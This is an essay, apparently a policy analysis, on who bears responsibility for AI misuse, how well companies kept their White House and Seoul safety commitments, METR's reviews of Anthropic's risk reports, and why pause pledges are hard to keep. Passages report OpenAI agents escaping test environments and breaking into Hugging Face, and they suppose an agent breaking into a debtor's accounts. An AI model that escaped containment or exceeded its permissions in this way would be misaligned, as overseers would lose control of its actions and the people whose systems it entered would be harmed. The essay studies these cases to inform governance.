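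Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They first included intimate images made without consent, but a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person consented. Many developers block all nudity anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider this worthwhile because users lose much less than they would if developers blocked models from writing emails. The correction suggests that developers should block a use at the level of the model when doing so prevents serious harm and takes little away from honest users, which is a better rule than the one in the essay's title.

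AI Snake Oil also gives developers more duties than its title implies. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should watch for misuse and report it, since misuse is easier to detect across hundreds of requests from one account than in a single request. They want outsiders to lead the tests of what attackers could achieve, because a developer that found a danger it could not remove would have to admit to releasing the model anyway. They also think that developers morally owe a share of what misuse costs society, because they profit from the good uses, but "legally speaking, we have no tool to enforce that".

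### Resilience and institutional reform

By November 2026 the two had widened the argument. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, STABL, and set out the view behind it. They accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But they expect people and organisations to change more slowly, and they expect this slower change to determine how fast AI affects society.

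They want to reform institutions. If AI can find new drugs but clinical trials still take years, for example, they would ask how to make testing faster and more efficient. They place other views on a chart with two axes, one for how seriously people take AI's potential and one for how seriously they take the obstacles between a new ability and its effects. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who try to protect society mainly by slowing the models down. People at the opposite corner treat existing professions and rules as fixed and expect technology to fit around them.

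Kapoor and colleagues favour using many defences against risk at once. They call the most neglected one resilience, which is a system's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor and Narayanan gave examples in an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*: rewards for people who report software flaws, security testing for schools and hospitals, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses, even if the attacker uses none.

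The weak point is who will build this resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record on the funding and coordination it requires. They present resilience as a policy that imposes no costs on AI companies, which fits badly with their earlier view that developers should share the costs of misuse. A levy on developers to fund better defences would reconcile the two. Without one, the public would pay to protect itself from products that others profit from. Until the defences exist, there is a case for asking more of developers.

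### Liability, reputation and small firms

Supporters of free markets favor a similar division of duties for different reasons. Fraud is already a crime, and people harmed by a company's carelessness can sue it. A developer whose model becomes known for helping criminals may also lose customers. Because courts judge harm after it occurs, nobody has to predict every danger in advance. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* likewise predicts that managing misuse will resemble cybersecurity and fraud prevention more than weapons control.

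Economists of law often assign liability to the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. Suppose, with invented figures, that fraudulent payment requests written by AI cost victims $10 million a year. The developer could halve this by making its model refuse to write any payment requests, but honest businesses would lose $40 million. The company that sells an email service built on the model could prevent $4 million of the fraud by spending $1 million on checking its customers. That company should carry the duty, because its precaution saves more than it costs. But if the developer knew of a flaw that it could fix for $100,000, the same reasoning would put that duty on the developer.

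Voluntary commitments can shut out small firms just as laws can. A $5 million audit costs a company with $5 billion in sales 0.1 percent of its revenue, but it costs a company with $10 million in sales 50 percent. If customers and officials come to expect the audits promised in the 2026 White House accord, smaller developers will have to pay to meet a standard they had no part in writing.

SB 1047 is a poor example of this danger, although its opponents often cited it as one. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have affected most start-ups indirectly, through the supply of open models. Fortune (2024) reported that much of Big Tech also criticized the bill, and large companies would have had little reason to oppose it if it protected them from competition.

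Some in this camp are open to legislation. Juan Londono, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry if it replaced state rules with a single statute. He considers a patchwork of rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Days later, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), he called the accord "in many ways a positive step" and welcomed it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

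The claim that existing law suffices is the least convincing part of the free-market case. A victim has to find out which model the criminal used, show that the developer was careless and prove that the carelessness contributed to the harm. Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. This limit matters most for the small firms that the argument is meant to protect, because a start-up with $10 million can do far more than $10 million of damage.

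### A fraud under the three positions

A developer rents its model to a company that sells an email assistant to small businesses. A stranger opens an account under a false name and has the assistant write 300 polite payment reminders to a building firm's customers. The wording is ordinary. The fraud is in the attached invoice, where the stranger later adds a false bank account number.

| | Developers bind themselves first | Outside regulation | Narrower duties |
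|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests the model for help with fraud, publishes the results and sets rules for customers | Meets a public standard, admits auditors and faces penalties | Discloses known weaknesses, and monitors use if it hosts the model |
| Deployer (the email company) | Follows the developer's rules and reports abuse | Meets legal duties to check customers and keep records | Carries the main duty to prevent fraud: checks customers, limits mass mailings and closes suspect accounts |
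| User | Repays the victims and faces prosecution | The same | The same |
| Reason for the division | The developer knows the model best | The public should decide how much risk it bears | The deployer can see more of the context |

Supporters of all three positions hold the stranger fully responsible, because the stranger lied and took the money, but they disagree about the two companies. Someone who wants developers to bind themselves would ask what the developer learned in testing and whether it acted on the findings. A supporter of outside regulation would add that neither company should decide alone how much fraud is acceptable.

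On the narrower view, the developer has done nothing wrong by supplying a model that writes good emails. The email company is better placed to notice a new customer who writes to 300 strangers in an afternoon. LeCun and Ng would regulate the email company's product. Narayanan and Kapoor would also ask the developer to monitor use if the model runs on the developer's servers. A free-market lawyer would let the victims sue whichever company was careless.

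This division works less well if the stranger downloads an open model and runs it at home. There is then no deployer to monitor the account, so only the victims' banks and email providers can still step in. LeCun could reply that the model adds little because fraudsters wrote convincing emails long before AI. It is reasonable to judge a release by how much it adds to what criminals could already do, and Narayanan and Kapoor propose the same test, which they call marginal risk. In 2024 they found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk in the creation of intimate images without consent. Someone has to keep measuring marginal risk because it will change as models improve.

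### Harm that no deployer could foresee

Safety engineers usually judge a system in the setting where it will be used, such as the roads and speeds a self-driving car is designed for. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety. Safety work on frontier models is largely "upstream", because it concerns dangers that are not specific to one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control. A company that builds an email assistant on a frontier model can test it on invoices, but has little chance of finding a fault that comes from the model's training and appears only in rare conditions.

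If the developer knows about the fault, supporters of narrower duties can readily accept a duty to warn, because the developer is then the least-cost avoider. If nobody knows, carelessness is hard to prove and the victim may bear the loss. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that resilience helps whatever the source of a harm. Free-market writers could accept compulsory insurance or strict liability, under which a company pays even if it took reasonable care. But strict liability would be a demanding duty for developers and would revive LeCun's worry about open models.

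### Capabilities that exist before any use

Some models can find ways into computer systems as soon as training ends. A thief could steal such a model's weights before its developer has released it, when there is no application to regulate. The essay *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some precautions belong at the model level and others at the deployment level, and that blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful.

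Kapoor and Narayanan answer that dangerous tools have spread before without disaster. Programs that search for software flaws have outperformed people for years and are free to download, and defenders use them in their own work. The US government once restricted the export of encryption and investigated a programmer for releasing it. It later relaxed the rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They also note that a would-be bioterrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill, all of which governments can make harder to obtain.

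Advocates of narrower duties mainly object that holding back models buys too little time. Open models follow the best closed ones within months, so a government that wanted to keep an ability scarce would need ever stricter controls. Toner, the former OpenAI director who wants companies to face outside rules, agrees on this point. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* accepts limits on access as part of a broader strategy but rejects them as the main strategy, especially over more than a couple of years.

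A few months can still matter a great deal. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders and that hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They also see value in testing before release if it gives defenders time to prepare. It follows from their argument that a developer whose model has a new and dangerous ability should secure the weights and warn the people who must defend against it. These narrow duties begin before anyone has used the model.

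### Agents that cause harm without a misuser

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without any criminal asking them to, but LeCun calls such incidents "totally preventable". In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he says that the agents did what people asked of them and that the test environments meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". Treasury Secretary Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible.

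Blame is easy to assign in this case because OpenAI was developer, deployer and user at once. The case is also a problem for LeCun's position, because the agents escaped during a developer's own testing, which is the kind of work he wants governments to leave alone. He could answer that containment rules, like rules on handling dangerous chemicals, govern how a laboratory works and not what it may study. That distinction is sensible, but by drawing it he would concede that developers have duties to the public before they have a product.

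An agent that a customer runs is a harder case. Suppose the email company tells an agent to collect overdue payments, and the agent breaks into a debtor's accounts to check whether the money is there. The company chose the task and gave the agent its permissions, so it should have limited those permissions. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) supports this answer by treating AI as a tool that people can and should control.

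If many customers' agents break into accounts and all run on the same model, the model is probably the cause, and only its developer can retrain it. Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2024 that their argument applied less strongly to accidents than to misuse. The developer's duties therefore grow as agents act with less supervision, because each deployer sees only its own agent, while the developer can compare failures across all of them.

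## Whether companies do what they promised

How much safety work the public can leave to developers depends partly on whether those developers keep their promises. This is hard to check because many promises are vague and most of the evidence is inside the companies. The best-studied promises are the ones companies made to the White House in 2023.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies agreed to eight commitments in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. The White House created no body to monitor the commitments.

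Even the scope of the commitments was uncertain. The July text covered models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market, so, read literally, it did not apply to a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4. The September text instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. A company earned a point for each indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

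OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53% in the full version of Wang and colleagues' paper and 52% in the abstract of the shorter conference version. The table below uses the scores from the full version.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
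| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Help people recognise AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Prioritise research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

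Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk the text lists, from biological weapons to models that copy themselves. They were also the only two to earn the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

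The 92% score for marking AI-made content overstates compliance. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, and most of those received full marks for a commitment that could not apply to them. Without this commitment, the overall average would fall to about 47%. The scoring had the opposite effect on model weights, where companies that largely do not train models could score zero for not documenting how they protect weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and recommend tailoring future commitments to what each company does.

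### How the scoring worked for model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so the companies promised to protect unreleased weights. Wang and colleagues split this promise into three indicators: storing the weights in a secure environment, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it for their jobs. "Yes" in the next table means they found public documents showing the practice.

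| Company | Secure environment | Insider-threat programme | Limited access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| Meta | No | No | No | 0% |

According to the paper's text, the remaining ten companies also scored zero, which makes eleven zeros and an average of 17%. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which has a zero in the text but full marks in the paper's table. The lower figure fits the rest of the text better, since Wang and colleagues write that no company received full marks and that only Anthropic disclosed an insider-threat programme.

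Google has defended its networks against foreign intelligence services for years, so it probably has a programme against insider threats but had not described it in a public document that the researchers found. The score for this commitment therefore reflects disclosure more than security.

### Silence and breach

A company could score zero in this study because it did nothing, because it did not disclose what it did, or because the researchers missed a document it had published. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies also sometimes have good reason for secrecy, since a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights would help someone steal them.

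Wang and colleagues reply that companies made these promises publicly to increase trust, so they should show how they keep them. They add that at least one company disclosed something on each part of the weight-security commitment, which suggests that the others could say more without harm. This is a fair argument for publishing more, but a company that has not documented a practice may still be keeping its promise.

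The scores can also be too high. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The researchers had little choice, because the promise was worded so broadly that "protecting children" could mean almost anything a company does for children.

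Wang and colleagues were stricter when a company's claim did not match the text of the commitment. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its program of rewards for finding security flaws but did not say whether the program covered its AI systems, and it received no point.

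A high score doesn't show that the promise changed anything. OpenAI had already hired outside experts to red-team GPT-4 and published the results in March 2023, four months before it signed. Every company in the study earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which companies selling a model would do anyway. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need to score companies before and after they signed and compare them with similar companies that never did. Wang and colleagues did neither. They suggest that signatories report within six months on what they have done, partly so that people can tell whether anything changed.

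### Early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74%, and non-members averaged 41%. A supporter of self-regulation could read these gaps as evidence that early commitment and peer pressure work.

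But the two findings are nearly the same, because the forum's six members by the end of 2024 were all among the seven early signatories. The seventh, Inflection, never joined and scored 37%, below the average of the companies that signed later, so early signing explains little by itself.

Membership may have helped, since the forum publishes technical reports on putting safety frameworks into practice and its members exchange information about risks. Belonging to it also earned most of them one of the 30 available points, but that accounts for only about three percentage points of a gap of more than 30. The gap probably has more to do with the kind of company that joins. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI build large models, employ safety researchers and publish long documents about their models and safety research. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories'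 existing business practices fitted the commitments better. Scores for Amazon and Meta from before they joined in May 2024 would help separate the effect of membership from that of size.

### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were easier to check in one respect, because each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was supposed to define what level of risk the company considered intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. The signatories were also more international than those of the White House commitments, and included Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

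Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they did not have to do anything new to meet the deadline. Naver followed in the summer of 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs in February 2025, most of them within days of the Paris summit. This timing is better evidence that a promise affected conduct than the White House scores are, because six companies are unlikely to have finished the same kind of document in the same fortnight by chance.

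METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025. Ten came from the sixteen original signatories, and two from Nvidia and the start-up Magic, which had joined the commitments after Seoul. The six original signatories missing from METR's list were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

A company could also meet the deadline with only a draft. xAI did so, and promised a revised version within three months. The revision came out in August 2025, more than three months late. A count of the documents published by the day of the summit would include xAI's draft on equal terms with Anthropic's framework, which had been in use for more than a year.

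The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until June 2026, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had not published a framework, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one. Neither company faced a penalty under the commitments. The index also found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. If a threshold isn't measurable, outsiders can't tell when a company has crossed it.

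A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it is to judge a company's conduct even after it has a framework. Google made the model available to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety report on it about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping its commitments and had called the March version experimental. The commitments ask for public transparency but set no deadline for reporting on a new model, so the critics could not point to a sentence that Google had plainly broken. They still had a good point about the purpose of the promise, since a safety report is most useful before people start to use the model.

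### Counting what companies disclose

Because checking companies' promises depends so much on public documents, some researchers measure how much companies disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which Wang and colleagues based their method, scores developers on 100 indicators covering the data and computing power behind a model, the model's abilities and risks, and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

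Part of the fall may come from revised indicators and the addition of several secretive companies to the index. IBM, the most transparent company in that edition, had scored only 53% on the White House commitments, lower than every member of the Frontier Model Forum. The two studies cover different years, but they also measure different things, since a company can be very open about its training data without testing whether its models could help someone make biological weapons.

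In February 2024, twenty technology companies signed an accord to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. A year later, many could list new policies and tools, but the accord had not made anyone responsible for verifying them. When the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed the accord in 2025, it therefore had to rely heavily on the companies' own accounts. It could record what the companies said they had introduced, but not how much deception their measures had stopped.

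Companies can also become more open with little effort. Anthropic has a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and explains what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same, while noting that the page does not prove that Anthropic has met its commitments. The page does give critics claims they can test, which most signatories have not provided.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

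The Future of Life Institute instead asks experts whether companies' safety practices are good enough. Its July 2026 index covers nine companies: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and sent the companies a survey to fill gaps. Seven reviewers then graded each company from A to F in each area and explained their grades in writing, and the institute averaged the grades.

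Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. The weakest area was "existential safety", meaning a company's plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. No company scored above a C- in this area, and most received a D or worse.

These grades measure whether a company's safety work is adequate, not just whether it kept its promises. A company could keep every promise and still fail if it had promised too little. DeepSeek signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments, so a compliance study has nothing to test, but the index's reviewers can still grade its safety work. They can also penalise a company for replacing a promise with a weaker one, as they did when several companies revised their pause pledges. Wang and colleagues would have had to score those companies against whichever version was in force.

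The drawback is that the grades depend more on judgement. Reviewers decide how much each indicator should count, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a C+ reflects agreement among the seven reviewers or a split between high and low grades. Wang and colleagues published all 480 of their scores with reasons, so anyone who disagrees with a score can change it and recalculate.

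The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, also has a position in the debate. It organised the 2023 letter that called for a pause, and it campaigns for stricter rules. The index's reviewers include Stuart Russell, who signed that letter, and Sneha Revanur, who runs an advocacy group for AI regulation. A developer could reasonably object that people who think frontier development is going much too fast will rarely give a high grade to a company that continues it. Some of the index's recommendations support this objection. It advises Anthropic to restore its earlier promise to pause and OpenAI to bring its lobbying into line with its stated commitments. Both may be good ideas, but neither tests whether the company did what it had promised.

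The objection affects the level of the grades more than their order. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took the first three places in both the index and the White House study, even though the index relied on experts' judgement in 2026 and the White House study on yes-or-no questions about documents from 2024. This agreement is some evidence that the three companies do more than Meta, which ranked below them in both. It is much weaker evidence that a C+ is the right grade, since a panel with a different view of the danger could have awarded a B+ or an F on the same facts. Both studies also draw mainly on what companies publish, so they could share a bias towards companies that publish more.

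### What companies do with outsiders' findings

An outsider who has found a specific flaw can check whether the company fixed it. Stephen Casper and three co-authors examined this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center. They collected 449 evaluations of frontier models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and specialist organisations, and extracted 1,120 separate findings.

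Researchers identified 211 adverse findings about a known model or developer that could count as safety hazards under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. They then searched for a specific, proportionate and public response to each, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model that the company attributed to the finding. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found none.

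Companies did not necessarily ignore the 86% of serious warnings that they did not publicly answer. A company may have fixed a flaw without mentioning who found it, already known about it, or disagreed with the evaluator. The figure has the same weakness as a zero in the White House study, because both depend on what companies choose to publish. But the Belfer researchers, unlike Wang and colleagues, started from specific, documented problems. A company could have answered most of them in a sentence or two without helping an attacker. The low rate of public responses is therefore clearer evidence of a choice than silence about weight security is.

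Casper and his co-authors found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some effect on government policy, but only one case involved binding action.

### METR's access to Anthropic

Evaluators can learn much more when a company shows them unpublished material. Anthropic has asked METR to review parts of its Risk Reports, in which it explains why it considers the danger from its models acceptable. In the first case, METR (2026) agreed with the February 2026 report that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that the report did not support this conclusion.

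In its report, Anthropic relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic planned changes to the report after the review, and METR published its assessments of both versions.

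Anthropic had published a safety report with evidence and a conclusion, which would have earned it full credit on a checklist. METR reviewed whether the evidence supported the conclusion, which none of the 30 indicators in the White House study measures.

A more serious problem emerged with the August 2026 report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic had told the public AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold based on a doubling. The company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

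METR read a private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that the report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already passed the company's early-warning threshold.

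Anthropic's public sentence was defensible as a statement of its central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty. Readers most needed to know the uncertainty because the company's own policy depended on whether the number was above or below two. No outsider could have noticed the omission without the private version. Anthropic had promised to publish its assessment of the risk and did so, and it also gave METR the material to criticise that assessment.

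METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was more than a review of the company's report. From mid-August to late October, METR's staff examined training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. Most of the staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They attributed most of the increase to AI.

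This estimate does not by itself show that the August report was wrong, since it describes the situation two months later and uses a somewhat different baseline from the policy. Comparing the private and public reports gives better evidence of understatement. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the project, nevertheless read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic's position that week, in a securities filing she quotes, was that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

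### What evaluators may publish

When a company gives reviewers inside access, it decides how much of the evidence reaches the public. The terms have changed within a few months. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have blocked that review entirely, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November work, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material.

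Anthropic made heavy use of its power to redact the November assessment. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk but had to leave out most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

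Anthropic's reason is plausible. If AI is speeding up research at one company, describing how it does so could speed up research everywhere, which would defeat the purpose of the assessment. But the same rule lets a company withhold embarrassing evidence, and readers cannot tell which reason led to a redaction. METR has the right to disclose that a redaction affected its findings. This is a partial safeguard because it shows readers where to be careful, though they still can't tell what to believe.

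Trust in the evaluator then matters more, and critics doubt that the present arrangements deserve it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. He found that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that donors to evaluators may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His most difficult objection is that evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient, which rules about past conflicts of interest don't remove.

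*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced all 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside their models. Developers carried out 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and in some cases the developers they evaluated helped fund them.

METR published two unwelcome findings about the company that had given it access, which suggests that evaluators can criticize companies they depend on for access. This doesn't show that other evaluators would do the same, or what reviews would find at companies that invite nobody because they expect a bad result. The auditors promised in the 2026 accord would also depend on the companies they review if each company chose its own.

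In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report at all. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Legislators could then read the evidence behind METR's conclusions without the company's permission, while keeping the technical details from its rivals.

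## Whether promises hold when they become costly

Most of the promises in the compliance studies were easy to keep, since a test or a report takes little more than staff time. But a developer that keeps a pledge to pause training can lose its place among the leaders, because its rivals may continue. Whether a company keeps such a pledge therefore depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do.

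### Two developers choose whether to pause

Suppose two equally strong developers, A and B, must each decide whether to pause for six months to finish their safeguards. The table shows each developer's hypothetical earnings in billions of dollars, after subtracting the losses it expects from accidents. A's earnings come first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
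| A continues | 10, 1 | 5, 5 |

Developers A and B each earn 8 if both pause and 5 if both continue, so both would rather pause together. But if B pauses, A earns 10 by continuing and 8 by pausing. If B continues, A earns 5 by continuing and 1 by pausing. A therefore earns more by continuing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both continue and earn 5 each.

An unconditional pledge does not change these figures. If A promises to pause whatever happens and B believes it, B gets 8 by pausing or 10 by continuing, so B continues. A then gets 1 if it keeps its word and 5 if it doesn't, so keeping the pledge leaves A 4 worse off without getting B to pause.

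A pledge that depends on what the rival does works better. Suppose A promises to pause for as long as B does, and to resume training as soon as it notices that B has not stopped. If A is sure to notice, B gets 8 by pausing and 5 by continuing, so it pauses. A could still get 10 by continuing in secret, but it now gives up only 2 by keeping its promise, instead of 4, so a smaller penalty is enough to make the promise credible. The pledge works less well if A might not notice that B has continued. If A has only a 30% chance of noticing, B gets 8.5 on average by continuing, which is more than the 8 it gets by pausing. B does better by pausing only if the chance is above 40%.

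An outside penalty changes the payoffs. If a government imposes a $5 billion fine on any developer that continues, continuing alone is worth $5 billion after the fine and continuing together is worth nothing. Pausing is then the better choice whatever the other developer does, so neither has to trust the other. A $3 billion fine has a less certain effect, because each developer would then want to do whatever the other does.

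Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a general rule for such cases. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. If *q* is the probability that A assigns to B's pausing, A should pause when

*q* × (both pause) + (1 − *q*) × (A pauses alone) > *q* × (A continues alone) + (1 − *q*) × (both continue).

With the $3 billion fine, this becomes 8*q* + (1 − *q*) > 7*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so A should pause if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. With no fine, no value of *q* is high enough. The rule yields five ways to make restraint more likely:

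- The developers trust each other more, which raises *q*.
- Pausing together becomes more valuable.
- Pausing alone becomes less costly.
- Continuing alone becomes less profitable.
- Continuing together becomes less attractive.

Fear of a disaster affects the decision to pause by lowering the value developers place on both continuing to race. If both came to think that outcome was worth nothing, each would do better to pause alone than to keep racing against a rival that continued. But each would then hope that the other paused first.

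Askell and her co-authors present this as a pessimistic case, because being first may bring little advantage and developers who deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating later. But they warn that real agreements are often too vague for one company to tell whether another has broken them. Safety frameworks have this problem too, as their successive versions show.

### How Anthropic rewrote its pause pledge

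Anthropic (2023) came close to an unconditional pledge in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 3, for example, covered models that might substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to secure its weights against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. The company promised to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the procedures for a level, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

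Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk even if other companies' models did. The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting the British government's call for such policies, Anthropic described the pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its own policy.

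By May 2025 Anthropic had reversed its position on rivals. In version 2.2 of its policy, it still promised to pause training if a model's abilities called for better security than it had in place. But a new footnote let it lower the required safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and make the case for regulation to the US government. The policy's changelog, which describes the most notable changes, does not mention this one.

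In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a smaller promise, which was to define the tests for level 4 before it trained level 3 models. It said the rule added unnecessary complexity. Two months later, it activated its level 3 safeguards, so the promise ended shortly before it would have mattered. But the same update that removed the promise also added a higher threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, so Anthropic had done part of the work it had promised.

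Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, changed much more. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect in July, says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The policy still requires a delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or have contributed to a dramatic acceleration in AI progress:

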